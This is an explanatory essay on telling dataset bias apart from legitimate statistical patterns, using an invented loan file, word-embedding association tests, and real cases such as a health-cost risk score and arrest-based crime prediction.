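# Telling Bias from Statistical Pattern in Training Data, and Detecting It Before Deployment

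## What training data records and what "bias" can mean

In machine learning, a program uses examples from the past, called training data, to fit a model, which is a formula that turns facts about a new case into a prediction. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such models on people, and data about people nearly always contains differences between groups. Some of these differences are mistakes in the data, others accurately record an unequal society, and many are harmless. The fitting procedure treats them all alike, as patterns that help prediction. Catching bias before a model goes into use therefore requires a way to tell it from the other patterns, and researchers disagree about how far that is possible.

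### One table, three histories

An invented lender shows the difficulty. Its file holds 900 loan applications:

| | Applicants | Got a loan | Got no loan | Share who got a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 360 | 240 | 60% |
| Women | 300 | 120 | 180 | 40% |

At least three different histories could produce this table. Suppose the lender offers a car loan, secured by the car, and a riskier, unsecured business loan. It approves 80% of applicants for the car loan and 20% for the business loan, regardless of sex. Most men (400 of 600) applied for the car loan, and most women (200 of 300) applied for the business loan. The lender therefore approved 320 men and 80 women for car loans, and 40 men and 40 women for business loans. These totals match the table, even though no officer treated a woman worse than a man who applied for the same loan.

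Suppose instead that 60% of the applicants of each sex would have repaid. The loan officers approved every man who would have repaid but only two-thirds of the women who would have, and refused the other 60 women.

The officers may instead have been fair and the file incomplete. In that case, 450 women applied and 270 got a loan, the same 60% rate as for men, but one branch kept the records of 150 of the successful women in a system that nobody merged with the main file.

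*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld and Mammo, 2018) describes a well-known real case similar to the product story. In an analysis of graduate admissions at Berkeley, the overall figures showed a bias against women, but the figures for individual departments showed the reverse. Women had applied more often to departments with low acceptance rates.

### What a model takes from the table

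A dataset of this kind has one row per case. The features are the columns the lender knows when it decides, such as income, occupation, product and sex. The label is the column the model has to predict, here whether the applicant got a loan. Sex is a protected attribute, meaning that people should not be treated unfairly because of it. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the favourable label, here 60% for men and 40% for women. The difference of 20 percentage points is the group gap, which is not enough on its own to determine why the rates differ.

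The target population is the set of people the data is supposed to represent. The right choice may not be obvious, and a different choice would produce a different dataset. For a loan-approval system, the candidates in Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) include the residents of a state, people who have applied for loans before and people with credit cards.

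What the model learns is the chance of a label given the features. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, write this as P[Y = 1 | V = v], the probability that the label Y is favourable for a person whose features V have the values v. With sex as the only feature, the estimate is a matter of counting:

P[loan | man] = 360/600 = 0.6

P[loan | woman] = 120/300 = 0.4

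With many features, counting no longer works, because hardly any two applicants share the same income, occupation and address. The program instead adjusts a flexible formula until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded labels as well as possible. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) explains that with enough data and a flexible enough formula, the result approaches the true conditional probability of the label. That label is the one recorded in the file, so more rows from the same source bring the model closer to 40% for women, whether that figure came from product choice, prejudiced officers or a forgotten branch system.

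Even a cleverer program could not work out both the officers' prejudice and the applicants' real quality from the file alone. Let q be the share of women who would repay, and p the share of those women whom officers wrongly reject. The file fixes only the product q × (1 − p) = 0.4. That fits q = 0.4 with no prejudice, q = 0.6 with one in three rejected, and q = 0.8 with half rejected. Adriaensen and colleagues find more generally that when a program learns the size of the bias jointly with the classifier, there is no longer a unique best classifier. They avoid this by taking p from domain knowledge, or from a small set of cases with both the biased and the correct label.

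To turn probabilities into decisions, the lender picks a cut-off, say 0.5, and approves everybody who reaches it. With sex as the only feature, this rule approves all 600 men and rejects all 300 women. The rule is good by the usual measure, since it agrees with the recorded label in 540 of 900 cases, compared with 480 if the lender approved everybody. But it turns a 20-point gap in the data into a 100-point gap in the decisions. Real models have more features and are seldom this crude, but turning their scores into decisions can also widen a gap.

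Deleting the column for sex does not reliably help, because other columns may carry the same information. A proxy is a feature, or a set of features, that can predict a protected attribute. In the product story, men make up 80% of the car-loan applicants but only half of the business-loan applicants, so the product is a weak proxy for sex. The product also helps predict risk, so a lender would be reluctant to discard it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of proxies: the name on a résumé, which is a single feature, and a person's browsing history, which is a combination of features.

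### Four meanings of one word

*Bias in Machine Learning (2020)*, a survey of the term, notes that "bias" in this field used to mean inductive bias, the prior assumptions that any learner needs. If nobody in the training data earns exactly $41,350, the model can still score someone who does, but only by assuming that people with similar incomes have similar outcomes, which no row of the data proves. Any conclusion that goes beyond the data requires some assumption of this kind, so inductive bias can't be eliminated, and it is not in itself unfair.

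Bias can also mean record error, a systematic difference between the data and the facts it is meant to record. Mitchell and colleagues call this statistical bias and include both unrepresentative samples and faulty measurement in it. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation of a tool for examining datasets, distinguishes bias from random noise, which averages out in a large dataset while bias does not. That is nearly right for a yes-or-no label, though random errors slightly shrink the gap between groups without reversing it. If a careless clerk enters the wrong outcome for one applicant in twenty, regardless of sex, the men's rate falls to 59% and the women's rises to 41%. Errors that fall mainly on one group can create a gap where none existed, as they did at the branch with the forgotten system.

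Societal skew is a gap between groups that exists in society and that the data records correctly. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "societal bias", which adds the judgement that the social structures behind the gap are objectionable. They illustrate this with crime data. Arrests are a poor measure of crime because police watch some groups more closely than others. If crime could be measured perfectly, the data would have no statistical bias, but in their view it would still be morally biased, because crime rates themselves reflect society's injustices, including decisions about what counts as a crime.

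The remaining meaning of "bias" is unfairness, where a person or group is treated worse than they should be. Unequal treatment is not always unfair. Hinnefeld and Mammo give the example of breast cancer, where a model that predicted equal rates for women and men would be wrong.

The same gap in the officer story can be societal skew or record error, depending on what the label is supposed to record. If the label records who got a loan, every row is correct and the gap is societal skew, but if it records who deserved one, the file is wrong about 60 women and the gap is record error. The lender decides which of these the label means, often without noticing.

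Philosophers have looked for something common to all these uses. Danks and London proposed that bias is any deviation from a standard. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that this would make every crime a "bias", because crime deviates from the standard of legal behaviour. They prefer Thomas Kelly's idea that bias is the violation of a symmetry that matters in the context. A biased coin violates the symmetry between heads and tails, and a biased sample violates the match between sample and population. With this definition, we can ask anyone who calls a dataset biased which symmetry it breaks and why that is bad, but the definition doesn't answer those questions. For example, the lender in the product story breaks one symmetry, equal approval rates for men and women, but respects another, equal approval rates for men and women who want the same product.

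### Where bias gets in

Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm by the stage of a system's life at which they arise. Several arise only when somebody builds, tests or uses the model. The first that concerns the data itself is historical bias, where even perfectly sampled and measured data can lead a model to harmful results because of the state of the world it records.

Bias can also enter through sampling. Of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image classifiers, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it was markedly worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom when the photograph came from Pakistan or India. Selection bias in the narrower sense also requires a link with the outcome, so that some combinations of group and outcome are more likely than others to be recorded, as when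 the successful women of one branch are missing from the file. Even a complete file of applicants can hide unfairness in how people came to apply. Mitchell and colleagues note that creditors choose whom to target with offers and may discourage others before they apply, and the file does not include the people who stayed away.

Measurement is flawed when a column is a less accurate proxy for the quantity of interest in one group than in another. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of using "days worked in the past three years" to measure job stability, which penalizes women who took maternity leave. In lending, Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have historically borrowed and repaid more through informal channels, and bank records omit those repayments.

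Labelling is the part of measurement that produces the values a model learns to predict, so labelling errors directly affect what it learns. Label bias means that labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. Hinnefeld and Mammo give the example of a dataset on misbehaviour at school that uses suspensions as its label. Schools suspend Black and Latinx children more often than white children for similar behaviour, so the label overstates how much those children misbehave.

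The route determines which fix will work. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague finds that his model for rating job candidates marks women down, so he also adds many more women. His model doesn't improve, because its labels are ratings by people who marked women down. The same applies to the loan file. Recovering the 150 lost records closes the gap if missing files caused it, but if the officers were prejudiced, 3,000 more women judged by them would again come out at 40%.

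Even so, the route is hard to identify from the finished data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning (2025)* points out that an unrepresentative sample can create false correlations between a sensitive characteristic and other features, and that these look very similar to the correlations left by historical injustice.

### Checking the data and checking the decisions

A check on the data requires only the dataset. DataEval, for instance, measures how strongly labels are associated with other recorded facts, and its documentation recommends doing this before training. Checking decisions requires a trained model and cases to run it on. One simple check is statistical parity, which tests whether the model gives favourable predictions to the same share of each group. The two kinds of check can give very different results for the same file, as happened with the cut-off of 0.5.

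A model's decisions are what affect people, but an experiment by Hinnefeld and Mammo suggests that testing only those decisions still leaves it unclear whether a gap between groups reflects bias or a real difference. They had data on about 130,000 Americans, with a score for how likely each was to sign up for a state agency's services. About 12% of the Black people and 54% of the white people scored above the midpoint. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and made damaged versions of the data, with a stricter standard for giving Black people a positive label (label bias), with a sample that favoured high-scoring white people, or with both. They then trained a model on each version and on the undamaged data, and applied six common fairness metrics to the predictions. All six indicated significant bias in the model trained on undamaged data, and most barely changed when the researchers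 added label bias. This is one dataset, and its "true" scores were themselves the output of an earlier model, so the exact sensitivities may not carry over to other data. The underlying problem probably does, because a metric that compares outcomes between groups registers a gap whatever its cause.

### When the data is text

Much training data is ordinary text, with no column for sex and no label. In such text, the differences between groups lie in which words people use together. These differences can be measured with word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word, which a program learns from the words that appear near it. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers per word, but this example uses two. Suppose "man" is (1, 0), "woman" is (0, 1), "engineer" is (4, 3) and "nurse" is (3, 4). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,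 which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, regardless of the vectors' lengths. "Nurse" has length √(3² + 4²) = 5 and "woman" has length 1, so their similarity is (3 × 0 + 4 × 1)/(5 × 1) = 0.8. The similarity of "nurse" to "man" is 0.6. For "engineer" the two figures are reversed. Suresh and Guttag use these two occupations to illustrate historical bias, since embeddings learned from news, web pages and Wikipedia place "nurse" nearer to words for women and "engineer" nearer to words for men. More women than men work as nurses, so the question is the same as with the loan table, whether a similarity like 0.8 reflects a fact about employment or a stereotype.

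### Two questions

Disputes about such cases depend on whether the data matches the world and, if it does, whether anyone may use the pattern. Answering the first question settles the missing-file case, because the gap disappears once somebody finds the 150 records. It doesn't settle the product case, where every row is correct and so is the 40% approval rate for women as a group. A model that uses sex but not product would still give a woman who wants a car loan a 40% chance of approval, when the lender approves 80% of car loan applicants.

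## The view that bias is a learned regularity, told apart only by its harm

Some researchers hold that a learning program cannot separate bias from pattern because bias is itself a pattern, distinguished only by the harm it does. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued for this in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, using experiments on word embeddings. In their draft, bias "is the regularities discovered", and prejudice is bias "identifiable only by its negative consequences". Those consequences arise when somebody acts on what a model has learned, so an algorithm that works from the data alone could not find and remove the prejudice.

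The draft's original title ended in "necessarily contain human biases", but the authors had dropped "necessarily" by the time *Science* published the article (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). In a later update to her blog post on the draft, Bryson (2016) called the published article "way better and more accurate" and said the authors were "slightly mortified" by parts of the draft. The change matters because experiments on a few collections of text can show that those collections contain human biases, but not that every collection must.

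### An association test for people and one for words

The experiments imitate the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which psychologists use to measure associations that people may not be aware of. A subject sorts words on a screen as fast as possible. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the pairings are swapped. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words. Psychologists report the effect as the difference in average response time (on a logarithmic scale) divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. For flowers and insects, the effect was 1.35 among 32 subjects.

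Bryson (2017), in *We didn't prove prejudice is true*, warns against reading this as "people find flowers more pleasant than insects". The test compares two whole sets of pairings, so its parts can't be interpreted separately. A fast pairing also doesn't have to express a belief. Korean Americans and Japanese Americans each pair their own group's names more easily with pleasant words, probably because people find familiar things pleasant.

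The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, replaces response time with cosine similarity. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, of equal size, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association score of a single word w is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

This example reuses the earlier invented vectors for "man", "woman", "engineer" and "nurse", and adds "programmer" at (24, 7) and "librarian" at (1, 1). A contains only "man", and B contains only "woman".

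| Word | Set | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| programmer | X | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| nurse | Y | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| librarian | Y | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

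effect size = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation over X and Y together

Here the averages are 0.44 and −0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.327, so the effect size is 0.54/0.327, or about 1.65. It cannot exceed 2, because pulling the two sets apart also increases the standard deviation.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recomputes for each split the test statistic, which is the sum of the scores in one set minus the sum in the other. The p-value is the share of splits that beat the real one:

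p = Pr[s(Xi, Yi, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)]

Four words allow only six splits. The real one gives a difference of 0.88 − (−0.20) = 1.08, and none of the others gives more. But a meaningless grouping would also give the largest difference one time in six, so this result is weak evidence. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 splits, so finding that the real one gives the largest difference is much stronger evidence.

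Caliskan and colleagues downloaded word vectors that the makers of GloVe, a widely used embedding program, had already trained on 840 billion words from the web. Each vector had 300 numbers. They then looked for published IATs on general social attitudes that came with usable word lists, and ran a WEAT on the same lists.

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size in embeddings | Effect size in people | Number of people |
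|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.35 | 32 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.66 | 32 |
| European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.41 | 1.17 | 26 |
| Male / female names | career / family | 1.81 | 0.72 | about 39,000 |
| Mathematics / arts | male / female words | 1.06 | 0.82 | about 28,000 |
| Science / arts | male / female words | 1.24 | 1.47 | 91 |
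| Mental / physical disease | temporary / permanent | 1.38 | 1.01 | 135 |
| Young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21 | 1.42 | about 43,000 |

Every association they tested appeared in the vectors, in the same direction as in people. The results also held for the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, and in a second set of vectors that a different program had learned from Google News. Because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, the effect size of 1.81 for careers, close to the ceiling of 2, doesn't show that web text is more sexist than the 39,000 people who scored 0.72. Word frequency can also distort such scores, and the researchers had to leave out some African American names that were too rare in the text.

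### The same method recovers facts

The authors built a variant, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, to find out whether the vectors also hold accurate information about society. It uses one set of target words, each with a known number attached, such as the percentage of women in an occupation. The score of a word is again the difference in average similarity, this time divided by the standard deviation of that word's similarities to all the attribute words:

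s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations, using eight female words ("she", "daughter") as A and eight male words as B, and compared the scores with American labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. They repeated this with 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Leslie, and found a correlation of 0.84 with 1990 census data. They suspect the age of the census data weakened the correlation.

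These correlations are high, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. Suppose writers doubled every imbalance, so that text treated an occupation with 60% women as if it had 70%, and one with 70% as if it had 90%. The correlation would be the same, because multiplying every imbalance by the same amount doesn't change it. The test shows that the vectors put occupations in roughly the right order, with roughly the right relative spacing, but not whether the text exaggerates the gaps between them.

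### Why the vectors don't mark prejudice

So the same measure of similarity finds a harmless liking for flowers, a prejudice about names and a fact about employment. Someone who saw only the figures 1.50, 1.53 and 1.41 could not tell which one was about race. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Narayanan sorts biases into prejudices that society finds unacceptable, facts about the real world, and innocuous associations. He writes that algorithms "don't have a good way of telling these apart".

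The draft's best argument for this view is that the same stereotypes can be harmful in one task and useful in another. Caliskan and colleagues imagine two tasks that involve gender stereotypes about occupations. The stereotypes do damage if a program judges the suitability of job applicants, but they are the information it needs to infer from historical job advertisements whether more men or women worked in a role. The vectors are identical in both tasks, so whatever definition of bias one prefers, no calculation on the vectors alone could label the stereotypes prejudiced in the first task and useful in the second.

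Standards also differ between cultures and change over time. The draft cites an IAT study that found more stigma toward people with mental illnesses than toward people with physical illnesses, and it reports the same result in embeddings. It raises the questions of whether this is a prejudice and who decides whether it should be corrected.

The draft went further, stating that "bias is meaning", so that removing bias necessarily damages meaning. Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist, objected in a comment on Narayanan's post. He did not see why "male" should be part of the meaning of "doctor", however strong the correlation, and suspected that the claim was circular. If meaning is defined as the pattern of a word's use, then bias is meaning by definition. Bryson replied that "maybe it's going too far" to say that all bias is meaning, though she still held that a word's meaning is the set of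 expectations people have about its use. The published article says only that the contexts of words capture much of what we mean by meaning. Daumé's objection leaves the argument from use intact, but it weakens the case against cleaning the vectors. If "doctor" can lose its association with men and still mean "doctor", then experiments are needed to find out how much a correction damages meaning.

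### Johnson and Kelly on what bias is

In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a similar view without relying on language. Johnson imagines a program that classifies people as good or bad with computers. It stores examples of people with their ages and labels, then gives each newcomer the most common label among the five examples closest in age. If most of the older examples are labeled "bad", an older newcomer gets that label too. The code contains no rule about older people, and the same procedure could sort skis from snowboards by length and width. Johnson calls this kind of bias truly implicit and thinks some human biases work the same way. For example, a person who sincerely denies that elderly people are bad with computers may still rush to help an elderly colleague join a video call.

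As with the loan table, the same examples, and so the same vote, could come from an unrepresentative sample, a prejudiced labeller or an accurate record of society. Removing age may not change the vote, because other features can act as proxies for it. Johnson concludes that algorithmic bias has no purely algorithmic solution.

Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, generalises this to say that bias is whatever leads from inconclusive evidence to a definite conclusion. For example, people's visual systems interpret images as if light came from above. This helps people see depth in the flat image on the retina, but it would mislead a deep-sea creature that lived above glowing cracks in the seabed. Bias in this sense is neither good nor bad in itself, and Johnson accepts that her account needs a further theory of what makes some biases bad.

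Thomas Kelly starts from bad biases. According to Johnson, he takes bias to be a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, which may be moral, practical or about how to form beliefs. A critical review, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, gives a counterexample of a basketball referee who always blames the attacking player for a certain kind of collision, even when the defender is at fault, and does so equally for both teams. He systematically departs from the rules, but he seems incompetent rather than biased.

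Kelly also allows a neutral sense of "bias", as in "a biased coin". Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing such a sense, and Kelly defends it in *In defense of bias* (2025). If Berker is right, Caliskan and her co-authors misused the word when they applied it to flowers and insects. They could call those associations "regularities" instead, but finding the objectionable ones would be just as hard.

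On both accounts, something outside the data must separate objectionable regularities from the rest. Kelly's account allows more ways to do this than the draft's, because harm is only one way to breach a norm. On Kelly's view, accuracy is also a norm, and a false record breaches it even if nobody acts on the record.

### Whether outside facts can do the sorting

This is a problem for the claim that prejudice is identifiable "only" by its consequences. Caliskan and colleagues compared occupation words with labour statistics and found that the associations were broadly accurate, without observing any harm. The same comparison could also show that an association is false. Bryson gives an example from the IAT, in which people pair "good" with the right hand far more easily than with the left. For centuries hardly anyone in Europe has believed that the left side of the body is bad, so the association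 is false as well as strong. She gave this example in reply to people who told her she had just proved that prejudices are true. She wrote that the experiments showed instead that "some biases reflect some aspects of historic reality".

But some associations cannot be checked against outside facts. Six of the ten WEATs in the published article, including all those on race, use pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes. No census records how pleasant a name is, so such an association can only be compared with other people's attitudes, which may share the prejudice.

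Even where there are facts to check an association against, its accuracy doesn't determine whether it does harm. *Biased bots*, from Princeton Engineering, reports that 77% of American computer programmers were men, so a model that links programming with men has learned something true. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time turned "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor" and the matching sentence about a nurse into "she is a nurse". Across the 50 occupations the researchers tested, the gender association of each word's vector almost perfectly predicted the pronoun. Google Translate had turned a correct statistic about an occupation into an unfounded statement about one person. Waters and Honenberger call a mismatch between a model and what it represents an "error bias", and different treatment of different groups an "inequality bias". A system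 can have one without the other.

The claim is therefore too broad. By checking associations against outside facts, people can show that some are false, and so find one kind of bias before any harm occurs. If an association is true, or if no fact could confirm or refute it, people still have to judge what effect it would have in use.

### Deciding at the point of use

The draft therefore argues for leaving the vectors alone and controlling what the system does with them. It compares an AI system to perception followed by action, and objects that "debiasing" the vectors, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had just proposed, distorts the perception. The published article recommends "the explicit characterization of acceptable behavior", either through mathematical rules against discrimination in decisions or through a separate component that holds rules of conduct. Bryson's example is the text prediction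 on a phone, which learns from what people write but never completes certain words. In a University of Bath press release, she adds that everybody can see and understand explicit rules.

This could work well for translation. A rule that the program must not supply a gender the original lacks would cover every occupation at once without changing the vectors. Such a rule is harder to write for another of the draft's examples, a program that scores film reviews as positive or negative by adding up the pleasantness of their words. A review would score higher with a European American name in it than with an African American one. The authors warn that hiding the names wouldn't be enough, because other words can act as proxies for race. The phone's list works because someone can write down the forbidden words, but the authors themselves say that embeddings absorb the whole spectrum of human biases,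 not just a few that someone could list.

Somebody also has to decide what is acceptable. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias*, an ethics article, points out that calling an algorithm biased often makes moral demands on other people to repair it or compensate its victims, and argues that such demands need a public justification.

Taken literally, the draft's definition would rule out finding prejudice before deployment, because there would be no consequences yet. Under the looser published wording, a bias is "stereotyped" if it comes from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, so a developer can draw on harm that has already happened elsewhere. The draft even recommends using the WEAT to choose training text with as little prejudice as possible. To do this, a developer would train a small embedding on the text, purely as a probe, and measure a list of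 associations. But people have to write the list, and the test misses any association they leave out. They also have to know what the text is for, since a strong link between "nurse" and "woman" is a reason to reject it for a program that screens résumés but to keep it for a historian of work.

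## The view that bias is an error in the record, found by comparison with outside facts

Bias can also be defined by comparison with outside facts. On this view, data is biased when it differs systematically from what it is supposed to record. Whether it does is an empirical question, like whether a thermometer reads two degrees too high, so people who disagree about politics can still check the answer.

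Hinnefeld and Mammo provide some support for this view. In one of their experiments, Black and white people had different true scores. In another, the researchers knew that the true rates were equal because they had used only the white people in their data and assigned race labels at random. This time, all six fairness metrics correctly rated the model trained on undamaged data as the least biased. The metrics were the same in both experiments, but knowing an outside fact made the second set of results easy to interpret.

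### Standards and constructs

Danks and London (2017) argue in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that calling an algorithm biased is uninformative until the speaker names the standard it deviates from. Driving data from Pittsburgh may be an unbiased record of driving in that city but a biased record of driving in the United States. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both shares deviate from the share of women in the population, but a dataset that reports them correctly contains no error about the two professions. Danks and London also allow moral and legal standards, whereas the view that bias is an error in the record uses only factual ones, so measurement can settle whether a dataset is biased.

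Much of what people want to record cannot be observed directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call things like health, merit and criminality "constructs", and point out that any measurement of them relies on an observable stand-in and on assumptions about how the two are related. They start with height, where the problem is simplest:

measured height = true height + error

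Random errors average out, but the exaggeration of height on dating websites is systematic. Both sexes exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more. If men add 3 cm on average and women add 1 cm, the profiles overstate the height gap between the sexes by 2 cm, however many profiles there are. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models used as judges, makes the same distinction, treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

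Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree, so nobody can establish it with a single test.

### The procedure, applied to the loan file

To look for record error, the lender from the earlier example first has to name the construct, which here is whether an applicant would repay. The file can't show what refused applicants would have done, so the lender also needs reference data, an outside source to compare the file with. Statistical methods can flag some suspicious labels without reference data, but here the lender can collect it by running an experiment. It picks 60 refused women and 60 refused men at random, lends to them and waits to see who repays.

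If the officers were prejudiced in the way described earlier, 60 of the 180 refused women would have repaid, and none of the refused men. The lender can therefore expect about 20 of the 60 women in the experiment to repay. If exactly 20 do, the estimated share is one-third, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of

√(1/3 × 2/3 / 60) ≈ 0.06

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 21% to 45%. That is between 38 and 81 wrong refusals among all 180 refused women. Adding the 120 women who got loans and repaid them, the lender estimates that 60% of female applicants would repay, with a range of 53% to 67%. The rate according to the label is 40%, which understates women's creditworthiness by 13 to 27 percentage points.

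The estimated error for men is zero, but the officers may still have refused some good male applicants. If 5% of the refused men would have repaid, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. But that 5% is only 12 people, or 2% of male applicants, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the sexes. The comparison has to be made separately for each group, because officers who wrongly refused a third of the good applicants of both sexes would have made the label inaccurate without creating a gap between men and women.

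### Health costs as a measure of need

The best-known real case concerns commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, with records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The tool gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

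The construct was the need for care, but the tool's label was the cost of care. The label is plausible because sick people generally cost more to treat than healthy ones, and Jacobs and Wallach call such plausibility "face validity". The label has weaker content validity, which requires a measure to cover what belongs to the construct and nothing else. Costs depend on access to care as well as on health, so a sick patient who seldom gets treatment has low costs and appears healthy.

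Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score against health itself. They reasoned that without bias, patients with the same score should be equally ill on average, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

Here Y is the patient's actual health, R is the risk score and E is the average. The equation did not hold, since at the 97th percentile of R, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

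The averages for the whole sample show why nobody could have found the error from the label alone:

| | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $7,540 | $8,442 | 12% higher |
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 | 58% higher |

Black patients' care costs more on average than white patients' care, so comparing average costs does not reveal that cost understates Black patients' need. The error appears only when costs are compared with illness figures. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that Black patients received $1,801 less care a year than white patients. Since Black patients' average cost is higher, that figure must compare patients who were equally ill.

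Testing how well the tool predicted its own label would also have missed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a later study of the same case, notes that the tool predicted cost equally well for both races. It also suggests that developers could catch such an error early. Using 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, the study compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible labels and identified the least biased.

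According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the finding on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label combining predicted costs and predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whether to detain a defendant. COMPAS, a tool that produces these scores, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this definition counts false arrests as reoffending and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest.

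To measure that error, researchers need an estimate of crime that doesn't come from the police. In 2016, Lum and Isaac compared drug arrests with survey estimates of drug use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes an earlier Seattle study in which Beckett and colleagues used surveys and field observation to estimate the racial make-up of people delivering drugs. Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at higher rates than white people who did, because the police concentrated their resources in particular places. The paper also cites a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate speeding in each neighbourhood. The number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after the researchers accounted for actual speeding.

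Such an error can reverse the meaning of a pattern. Suppose one drug offence in 5 leads to an arrest in a heavily policed district, and one in 20 elsewhere. Two people, one from each area, have two arrests each. The simplest guess is that the first committed 10 offences and the second 40. Two arrests are weak evidence, so a careful statistician would move both guesses towards the average, say to 15 and 30. If both people keep offending at the same rate, the first can expect 15/5 = 3 more arrests and the second 30/20 = 1.5. A model trained on arrests will therefore rate the first person as the greater risk, although the second probably commits twice as many offences.

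Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a feature is linked to more arrests but less crime among people who are alike on the model's other features. Under fairly mild conditions, adding that feature makes the model better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime. Only knowledge of the true outcome could reveal that the extra accuracy on the recorded label is misleading.

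That knowledge is hard to get. When the researchers used real records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one American county, they had to simulate who went on to offend, because unreported crimes leave no official record. They could say which features a developer should drop under various assumptions about crime, but not which assumption was true.

### The ages of women and men online

Age is easier to check against outside facts because everybody has a date of birth. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) chose it for this reason in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. They collected 657,035 Google images for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and had three people assign each face to one of seven age bands. In searches that didn't mention gender, women appeared 0.37 of a band younger than men on average.

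The reference data was American census and labour statistics, which show no clear difference between the ages of working women and men. In 2023, the share of women in an occupation had almost no correlation with the median age of its workers (−0.046 across 594 occupations). The statistics gave ages by sex for only five broad industries, so the researchers sorted 867 occupations into them. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in every year from 2019 to 2023, but younger than men in the Google images.

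The size of the distortion in each industry is uncertain because the researchers gave every occupation equal weight within its industry, while the official figures count workers. A rare occupation therefore affects the image average as much as a common one. This could change the size of the gap, but it is unlikely to have reversed the gap's direction in three industries, and in the same way each time.

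For text, they used vectors from GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to measure how close each social category was to sentences about men or women and to sentences about old or young people. Categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older people, with a correlation of 0.87, and eight other language models showed the same pattern. The comparison with official statistics is looser here, because vectors don't give ages in years and many of the categories aren't occupations. Still, the workforce can't easily explain a correlation of 0.87, because the corresponding figure there is close to zero.

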